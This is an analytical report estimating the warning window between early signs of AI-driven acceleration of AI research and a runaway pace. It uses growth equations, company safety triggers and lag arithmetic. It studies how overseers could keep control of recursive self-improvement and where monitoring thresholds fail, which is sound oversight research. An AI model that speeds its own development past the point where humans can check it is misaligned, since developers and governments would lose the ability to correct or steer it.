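# How much warning leading indicators could give before runaway AI progress

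## What a warning window is and why AI research could speed itself up

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If the better systems take over more of that research and do it faster, AI progress could speed itself up. The warning window is the time between the first detectable sign of this self-acceleration and a runaway pace, meaning progress too fast for developers or governments to steer. Nobody has observed such a window, so any figure for its length is an estimate based on models of how research speeds up, records of how fast AI has improved so far, and how long institutions take to notice and respond to a change.

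The signs are leading indicators, measurements that change before the outcome they warn of, as a barometer falls before a storm. For AI research, the candidates include the share of research work that AI systems do and how fast better software gets more out of the same computers. A pace multiple of 2 means that two years of progress at some earlier, stated rate now take one. Runaway pace will mean a multiple of 10, at which a year of earlier progress takes about five weeks. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to estimate when that speed-up would arrive. (R&D is research and development.)

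At the end of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, their share of approved code had passed 80% by May. Anthropic was also developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an analysis by the independent evaluator METR, reported by Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

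### The loop

Companies improve their AI by adding computing hardware or by improving software, which here covers algorithms, training data, code and the tools around a model. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model for AI research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

In this loop, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces even better AI systems.

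"Enlarge" covers several different gains. If researchers halve the computation a model needs for a given piece of work, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the company has twice as many automated researchers without buying more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates efficiency improvements of this kind from capability improvements, where a new system does things that older ones did badly or couldn't do at all. The two overlap in practice, since a company that learns to train models with less computation can use what it saves to train a larger and more capable one.

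The AI research workforce could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate its size roughly by counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per working day is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI already does research at expert level, that it costs no more to run than today's systems, and that the company uses all of this capacity for research. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, though Chan and colleagues point out that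 a great many mediocre researchers may not match one brilliant one.

They also make a simpler argument from the reverse case: AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that adding researchers would speed up progress. A laboratory could lose far more from a tenfold cut in staff than it would gain from a tenfold increase, if something other than staff became scarce after the increase.

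Technology has had loops like this before. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, and nobody lost control of chip design as a result. AI research may differ in how much of the work is inside the loop. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. The limit is full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI research without human labour. A warning window can exist because the share of work inside the loop rises over time, so the loop strengthens gradually. If AI went overnight from doing none of the research to doing all of it, there would be no early sign to detect.

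### From Good's explosion to Solomonoff's dates

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known 1965 version, which Ord (2026) quotes at length in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how quickly, so the explosion could last an afternoon or a century.

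*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) added dates to the idea that AI research could speed itself up. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, observed that the work of several thousand scientists and engineers was halving the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the research community would be twice as large and the next halving would take two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial researchers, so the halving after that would come sooner still.

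Ord retells the model in rounder numbers. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The digital researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in 1 year, the one after in half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

All the doublings in the series finish within four years, however many there are. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out nearly the same series in 1996, and Hutter's 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* quotes it.) In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If that were two years, ten doublings would take twenty years and a hundred would take two hundred, and no date would stand out as the end. When each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the total time has a limit, so it makes sense to ask how much is left.

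Waiting for certainty also uses up warning time. In this series, the time remaining after any doubling equals the length of that doubling. An observer who wants proof of acceleration has to see the second doubling finish faster than the first, which happens at the end of year three, with one year left. Waiting for another doubling to confirm it uses up half of that year.

Solomonoff's own figures depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the entire human computer science community, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore lengthens the wait less than fivefold. This is because most of the time passes while the artificial community is still small and growing slowly, and once it is large, the remaining growth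 is fast on any budget.

Whether growth could become infinite hardly matters for a warning window, because progress would reach a runaway pace first. In Ord's retelling, the fifth doubling begins after three years and nine months and takes an eighth of a year, sixteen times faster than the first. Even if the process broke down shortly afterwards, it would already have gone through the whole window. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected growth of "at least 100" times over the eleven-year version. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinite endpoint literally.

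Solomonoff also worried about how people would use the time. A research community a hundred times larger might achieve in one year as much as the previous century had, which produced relativity, the automobile, the fusion bomb and the laser. Societies had usually had much longer to adapt to a new technology, and Solomonoff thought they had often used that time poorly. Nuclear energy was the main example.

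### Four frictions

The series of 2, 1 and ½ years holds only if nothing slows progress. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that would, each with a different effect on the warning window: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs.

Research has diminishing returns when the easy ideas are found first, later advances take more effort, and extra researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The outcome then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If difficulty grows faster, each doubling takes longer than the last. The early signs were real, but runaway progress never follows, so the window has no end. If the workforce grows only slightly faster, each doubling is only slightly shorter than the last, and the window could be very long.

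Compute means the computing hardware and operations that companies use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. Even a million automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and if the stock of chips grows slowly, many ideas will have to wait. This lengthens the warning window, because progress can't get far ahead of the experiments. It lengthens the window less if researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large systems. They might get better at this while the window is open, in which case an estimate of its length made at the start would be too long.

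A shortage of data would affect some fields more than others. Companies have relied on text from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts, and neither grows fast enough to keep up indefinitely. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from automatic checks of their own attempts. Much of AI research allows this too, since an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether it works better. In biology, checking a result often means waiting for a laboratory experiment. A data shortage might therefore hold AI back in medicine while doing little to slow the loop. In that case, anyone who judged the remaining time from progress in medicine would overestimate it.

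Hard-to-automate tasks matter because a project can't finish before its slowest part does. Suppose AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed. The project would run twice as fast. It would run ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work, and a hundred times as fast if AI did 99%. Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, but the example shows the general pattern. The share of work done by AI can climb for a long time while the pace barely changes, and then automating the last few tasks produces most of the speedup. The warning window is long if it is counted from the first rise in that share, but much of it would feel uneventful because most of the acceleration would come at the end. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

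Some processes also take a minimum amount of time, however clever the researchers are. The main one is the training run, the long computation that produces a new model, which can take three months or more. As long as each round of the loop has to include a training run, the rounds can't become arbitrarily short. Ord shows that with such a minimum, AI capability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could never become infinite in a finite time, as it does in Solomonoff's model. The minimum slows progress at the end of the window, when it would otherwise be fastest. But it also means that progress arrives in a few large steps, which leaves few measurements from which to judge a trend. Companies may also find ways around the minimum, for instance by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

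Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all four, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. They also judge that automation had not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### What is left after the delays

A warning is only worth something if people can act on it in time, and three delays come between the sign and the action. Detection lag runs from a change in AI research to the measurement that picks it up. Reporting lag runs from the measurement to the people who could do something about it. It deserves a separate entry because companies use their newest systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could take place before any outsider sees it. Response time runs from the moment those people know to the moment their action has an effect, whether the action is a company's decision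 to slow its own research or a government's order. Subtracting all three from the warning window gives the usable window:

usable window = warning window − detection lag − reporting lag − response time

A warning window of 12 months can be too short even if everyone works diligently. If measurement and reporting together take 4 months and the response takes 9, the usable window is 12 − 4 − 9 = −1 month. If the first sign appears on 1 January, the people in charge learn of it on 1 May and their action takes effect on 1 February of the following year, a month after AI research reaches runaway pace.

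At ten times the earlier pace, that missing month contains ten months' worth of earlier progress, so the action comes when systems are most of a year more advanced, by the old measure, than those it was designed for. Saving a month on measurement early in the year helps as much as saving a month on the response, because either brings the action forward by a month at the end of the window, when progress is fastest. The lags may not stay fixed either. Hutter imagined people outside an accelerating process recording it and analysing the records in slow motion, falling further behind as they went.

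The subtraction assumes that nobody starts on a response until the report is in, but some of the work can be done earlier. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow. If preparation cut the response in the example from 9 months to 3, the usable window would go from minus one month to five months. Acting on an earlier, weaker sign would add more time but cause more false alarms, because any of the four frictions might have stopped the acceleration anyway.

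## Where the window starts and where it ends

The length of a warning window depends on which event counts as the warning and which marks the point when it is too late, and people who model the same process can choose different events. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, progress reaches 2x after two years, 4x after three, 8x after three and a half, and 16x after three years and nine months. An analyst who counts from the beginning to 16x gets a window of 45 months, while one who counts from 4x to 8x gets six months.

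### Signs that could open the window

The earliest available sign is AI's share of the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data on this share, along with figures on the pace of progress, to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. But the share can be measured in several ways. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, yet the proportion of R&D work it completed with only high-level human supervision was 1% in March and 26% in August. If the window opens when AI does half the research, it had opened by May as measured by code, but had still not opened in August as measured by work done with only high-level supervision.

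Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation, which measures AI's contribution by effort, was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total research effort would be about four times what the humans supply alone. It may well be worth less, since agents can spend a day on attempts that nobody uses, so the trend in this ratio is more informative than its level. Progress may also barely speed up while AI takes over the easier tasks, so a warning window that starts when AI's share of the work rises will start early, and sometimes no runaway progress will follow.

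A measured pace multiple above 1 is closer to what people worry about, but it needs a baseline. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about 1.9x its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 2020 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress had already sped up by 2024, the same pace would give a higher multiple against the older baseline.

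It also matters which progress the multiple describes. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. On that assumption, if software improves at three times its old rate while compute grows as before, overall progress runs at only 2x:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

The speed-up in researchers' own work is larger again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which would require software progress to run about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up by more than that. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep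 growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

So the same laboratory could have a speed-up of 10x in labour, 3x in software and 2x overall. An alarm based on labour would go off much earlier than one based on overall progress, but labour speed-ups are hard to measure. Anthropic staff informally put theirs at about 12x, which is close to Cotra's figure. However, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and its previous research found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

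### The triggers in company policies

A company's safety policy can turn one of these signs into an official warning. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets a threshold for automated R&D. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

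The central condition for dramatic acceleration is that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

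"Double the rate" means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It doesn't mean that researchers are twice as productive, which would be a much weaker condition. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because the February wording, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could mean either.

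The July version also excludes cases where AI makes progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays flat because something else, such as growth in compute, is slowing down. Anthropic's reason is that a flat trend may well stay flat. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to mark the onset of self-acceleration, but it makes the threshold less useful as a warning. AI could take over more and more of the work without meeting the threshold, and the pace would jump if the offsetting slowdown then ended. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible additions.

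OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement, one of the three areas of dangerous capability it covers. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches Critical, which means fully automated AI research, when it either is a superhuman research scientist or causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

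That wording may since have changed. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework's Critical level in *Path to Astra*, though for cybersecurity.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a level for accelerated machine-learning research at a substantial speed-up over 2020–2024 rates, such as 2x.

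OpenAI's 5x is therefore the outlier. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold was met. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at 5x equal 35 months of progress at the earlier rate. Three months would equal 15. The essay also objects that OpenAI defined neither "several months" nor a "generational improvement". This seems to me the more serious problem, because the company could argue in good faith for either reading while the months went by.

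### Leading and lagging triggers

A leading trigger can go off before the pace of progress changes, while a lagging one can go off only afterwards. OpenAI has two routes to Critical, and it labels the superhuman research scientist the leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up the lagging one. But a leading trigger can still miss early acceleration if it tests for full automation, such as a superhuman scientist or the replacement of every researcher. METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, pointed out that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation, and asked the company to publish more leading indicators.

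The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes halting sooner, once models succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two months. An outside body could run that test without waiting for any speed-up to appear. But success on long test tasks may not carry over to real research, so a halt might come when no acceleration was on the way.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" covers both kinds of trigger. To observe a doubling, a company needs enough new models to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good release, and those models take time to build. A company can declare an expected doubling without that wait. Cotra reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. But the date of the alarm then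 depends on a forecast made by the company that the alarm would constrain. Anthropic's wording also sets no limit on how far ahead the expected doubling may lie.

Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed also takes judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentator Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate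 1.97 from 2, so people can disagree by months about when an alarm set at exactly 2x should go off.

### What counts as runaway

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This covers both a speedup of barely more than 2x (two years of progress in eleven months) and one of 60x (five years in one month). They say a precise definition is tricky and leave it to future work.

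Forethought uses more specific thresholds of more than 3 years, or more than 10 years, of progress in less than one year. Language models went from a research curiosity to a mass product in the three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress correspond to a thousandfold increase and ten years to a ten-billionfold increase.

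These are amounts of progress, whereas a pace multiple is a speed. A burst at 10x that died out after a month would add only ten months of progress and satisfy neither definition. If progress accelerates throughout a year and adds up to ten years' worth, its pace passes 10x before the year is over, so anyone who waits for the annual total will learn of the runaway pace after it has begun. Forethought's main simulations also start late for a warning, because they begin once AI can already do all AI research, and software progress immediately jumps to a median of 8x.

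A third approach ignores speed. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, study "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues quote this as the point where AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They consider it necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. It isn't sufficient for a runaway pace, since self-sustaining acceleration could still take decades to bring progress to 10x. Progress could also reach 10x without it if companies kept adding chips fast enough.

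The start of self-sustaining acceleration matters more for which responses would still work. Before that point, a government could stop the acceleration by limiting the supply of new chips. Afterwards it would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already own, which is more intrusive. But this point is hard to use as the end of the window, because nobody can observe it directly while companies keep hiring and buying hardware. Companies would have to hold their staff and hardware constant and see whether progress still accelerated.

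### Why 2x and 10x

The worked examples usually set the alarm at a 2x speed-up, because Anthropic has a written trigger at that level and smaller speed-ups are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Even METR's estimate of 1.9x, made with access to internal data, had a range extending down to 1.3x.

This report usually ends the window when progress reaches 10x its earlier pace, where Chan and colleagues stop their own calculation. Faster progress leaves any check more out of date, though nothing special happens to the technology at 10x. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The table shows how long the progress made during each of those intervals would have taken at the earlier pace.

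| Pace multiple | Time for one year of earlier progress | Earlier progress between two risk reports | Earlier progress during a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 2 months |
| 5x | 10 weeks | 15 to 30 months | 5 months |
| 10x | 5 weeks | 2.5 to 5 years | 10 months |

At 2x the old pace of progress, this schedule is uncomfortable but workable. At 10x, the systems in a risk report could be several years out of date, measured at the old pace, by the time the next report comes out. A company that checked its models every week could perhaps keep control at 10x, but a government that needs a year to pass a law might lose control well before progress got that fast.

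Both multiples here refer to software progress, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Anthropic's trigger refers to overall progress. If compute keeps growing at its previous rate, and we use Forethought's even split between compute and software, the trigger would go off only when software progress reached about 3x. On the same assumptions, 10x software progress means 5.5x overall progress.

The choice of start usually matters more than the end, because the early doublings take longest. In Solomonoff's series, moving the start from 2x to 4x shortens the window by a year, while moving the end from 8x to 16x lengthens it by three months.

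## Calculating the time left from shrinking doubling times

In Solomonoff's series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which requires that ideas never get harder to find. If they do get harder, each doubling may still take a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, but that fraction will be closer to 1. The time left depends on that fraction and on the length of the first doubling.

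Forethought shows where the fraction comes from with a toy model in which AI research consists of writing papers. At first, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling requires three papers because the easiest ideas are gone, and two researchers write them in a month and a half. Each later doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% as long. The doublings last 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and together they take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

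If each doubling needed three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress would keep slowing. If each needed exactly twice as many, every doubling would take two months.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues replace the papers with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability a fixed stock of hardware yields, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can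 achieve in a month.

Under full automation, all the research labour comes from AI, so E depends on A. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A (E = kA, where k is a constant). This is straightforward when models need less compute to run, because the company can then run more copies on the same chips. When models need less compute to train, the company gets a better model rather than more copies, and someone has to decide how many extra researchers the improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number is proportional to the efficiency gain, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". Their central case relies on it because the 4.5-month doubling time used there refers to training.

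Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that fixes the starting speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g, the proportion by which A grows per month:

g = c · A^ε, with ε = λ − β

If the acceleration exponent ε (epsilon) is above zero, the growth rate increases as A rises. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If ε is below zero, the growth rate falls as A rises.

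The next step is to find how fast g itself rises. If A grows by 1%, A^ε grows by about ε%. Since A is growing at the rate g, g must be growing at the rate ε·g, and multiplying by g turns this proportional increase into an absolute one:

dg/dt = ε · g²

The reciprocal, 1/g, behaves more simply. When g rises by a small amount, 1/g falls by that amount divided by g². The two squares cancel, so 1/g falls by ε every month, whatever the pace:

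1/g = 1/g₀ − ε·t

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the time since then. This is a straight line, and it reaches zero at

T = 1/(ε·g₀)

when growth would be infinite. The doubling time at any moment is 0.69 times 1/g, so it also falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the same date. Ord arrives at T by another route, adding up the time that each small gain in A takes, all the way to infinity.

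### The central case

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of rough estimates for three areas of AI research. A doubling of A doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40 = 2.64. The harder ideas divide it by 2^1.01 = 2.01. After each doubling, progress is therefore 2.64 ÷ 2.01 = 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. (A λ above 1 is odd, since it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1.)

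For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The following ones take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31^8.5 is about 10. To avoid dealing with half a doubling, Chan and colleagues add up nine, using the formula for a geometric series:

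4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Without the 0.76⁹, the formula covers all the doublings there could ever be:

T = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

Infinite growth would therefore come only two months after a tenfold pace.

The 4.5-month figure is slightly ambiguous. If it is the length of the first doubling, during which progress is already speeding up, the doubling time at the very start must have been longer, about 5.1 months. But the estimate describes a past trend, so it may be more natural to treat 4.5 months as the doubling time at the start. Then T = 4.5 ÷ (0.69 × 0.39), or just under 17 months, and every window calculated from T is about an eighth shorter. The worked examples use 19 months.

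The choice of estimate matters more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training in the largest models and tenfold a year for the whole process. These correspond to doubling times of 9.1 and 3.6 months, so with the same ε, T would be 38 and 15 months respectively.

Here r means λ/β, as it does for Chan and colleagues, whereas Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The difference is easy to miss because both come to about 1.39 in the central case. Both also pass 1 when λ equals β. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio would be 1.4, almost the same as in the central case, but Ord's r would be 1.2. Each doubling would then take 87% as long as the last, and T would be 35 months.

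### From the alarm to a runaway pace

Let m be the pace multiple, the current growth rate divided by the starting one. Dividing the straight line for 1/g by its starting value gives

1/m = 1 − t/T

so progress reaches a multiple of m after T·(1 − 1/m) months. Subtracting the date of the alarm from the date of the runaway pace, M, gives the warning window:

window = T · (1/m − 1/M)

For a 2x alarm and a 10x runaway pace, the time left is 19 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 7.6 months. The table gives the result for other alarms.

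| Alarm | Months since full automation | Months left until 10x | Pace one month after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.4 | 12.7 | 1.4x |
| 1.5x | 6.3 | 10.8 | 1.6x |
| 2x | 9.5 | 7.6 | 2.2x |
| 3x | 12.7 | 4.4 | 3.6x |
| 5x | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8x |

An alarm set at 5x goes off when 89% of the time to 10x has passed, because the growth rate increases at a speed proportional to its square (dg/dt = ε·g²). When progress is five times as fast, the pace climbs 25 times as fast, since each doubling of A takes a fifth as long and raises a growth rate that is already five times as large. Half of the 19 months pass before the pace doubles.

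An alarm that goes off at a lower speed is therefore more valuable than the ability to stay in control at a higher one. If better measurement let a company set its alarm at 1.5x instead of 2x, it would gain 3.2 months. If the company could instead stay in control up to 20x, it would gain less than one month. Measurement delays also matter more later on, because the pace rises from 2x to 2.2x during a one-month delay early on but from 5x to 6.8x during a later one.

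In the 7.6 months between 2x and 10x, AI would advance about as much as it would in two and a half years at the starting pace.

### Does the straight line hold?

The infinite growth at T barely affects the calculation, because stopping the count at 10x leaves out the last 1.9 months, where the equation is least believable. But the equation could fail earlier. Economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues point out, while growth in the central case starts at several hundred percent a year.

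Even an accelerating process may not follow the straight line. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the first month's pace is 1x, the second month's is 2x. From those two readings alone, the window formula gives T = 2 months and predicts 10x in another 0.8 months. But the same readings also fit growth that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, in which case 10x would be eight months away, ten times as long.

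### Limits on compute and data

Chan and colleagues leave limits on compute and data out of the equation for simplicity. Reaching 10x in the central case requires a roughly 370-fold gain in software efficiency on the same chips. Gains of that size have happened before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. But companies were also adding chips very quickly over those years, and some of the improvements may have depended on the extra chips.

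Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could be real and still stop early. AI may get very good at improving one part of the process and be of little help with another. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that step's computation entirely, the total would fall only by half, which is one doubling of A. The central case needs 8.5. They call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. The early readings during a spurt could look just like the start of the central case, so an alarm might correctly go off at 1.3x without a runaway pace following.

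It is unclear how much weight to give these limits. In a note on the same work, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, of experiments and of several kinds of compute among the things that could end an acceleration, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The simplifying assumption of a fixed stock of chips could also make the estimated window too long, because better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips.

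### Before full automation

The most serious practical problem is that the window formula counts time from full automation. A company could reach 2x well before then, and Anthropic's estimated 1.9x came while people still did part of the research. The formula doesn't apply directly to figures from before full automation.

While people do some of the work, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds less than 1% to total research labour, because the human part of the workforce doesn't grow with it. If it adds 0.5%, the central case's λ and β give an acceleration exponent of 0.5 × 1.40 − 1.01 = −0.31, and progress would slow down again unless the company added staff or chips. The exponent is zero when the gain adds about 0.72%. If it adds 0.9%, the exponent is 0.25, and going from 2x to 10x takes about 12 months instead of 7.6.

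Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers partial automation. They add up every route by which better software helps to improve software further. Progress accelerates without outside help if a 1% gain in software (A) raises its rate of improvement (dA/dt) by more than 1% in total. In the central case, the increase is 1.39%.

They also made a rough estimate of whether AI research had reached that point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, an efficiency gain of about 15% raises a model's score by one point, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive to keep the loop going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer Claude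 model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (1.09^16 is about 4), well short of the 15% needed.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so the true return over that period was probably lower still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the return per point is rising, the exponent is rising too, from below zero towards 0.39 or beyond. A 2x reading during that rise could come long before 10x or not very long before it, and the formula for full automation doesn't determine which.

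### A jump at the start

Chan and colleagues also use today's doubling time as the first one after full automation, which assumes that the automated workforce initially does exactly as much research as the people it replaces. That seems inconsistent with their own estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. With λ at 1.40, even ten times as much research labour would multiply the pace of progress by 25, taking it past 10x on the first day. The equation probably doesn't hold for so sudden a change, but some jump seems plausible.

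Forethought makes a more modest guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, a jump in pace to between 3x and 6x. The window formula still applies, because once research is fully automated it needs only the current pace and the exponent. In the central case, a jump to 3x would leave 4.4 months until 10x, and a jump to 6x would leave 1.3 months.

There may be no jump if the first systems able to do all the research need a great deal of computation to run. Forethought considers the possibility that they would need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly the staff of the leading companies, and the central case's starting point would be about right.

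If the pace jumped straight from 1x to 6x, the 1.5x, 2x and 5x alarms would all go off together, and the most sensitive one would give no extra warning. If partial automation raises the pace gradually first, the alarms go off one at a time, and some of the warning comes before the 19 months begin.

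## When returns to research are close to the threshold

In the central case, the acceleration exponent (ε) is 0.39. If it were zero, each doubling of software efficiency would take as long as the last, and the returns to research effort (r) would equal 1. If ε is only slightly above zero, AI research still speeds up by itself, but takes years to reach a runaway pace. That leaves a long warning period, though for much of it the speed-up is hard to detect because it is smaller than the errors in measuring it.

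The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only ε. T is again the time until growth would become infinite. The values of r assume that β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, stays at 1.01.

| ε | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | T | Window from 2x to 10x | Gain in software efficiency before 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 93% | 67 months | 27 months | 10 billion-fold |
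| 0.2 | 1.2 | 87% | 35 months | 14 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 19 months | 7.6 months | 370-fold |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 9 months | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

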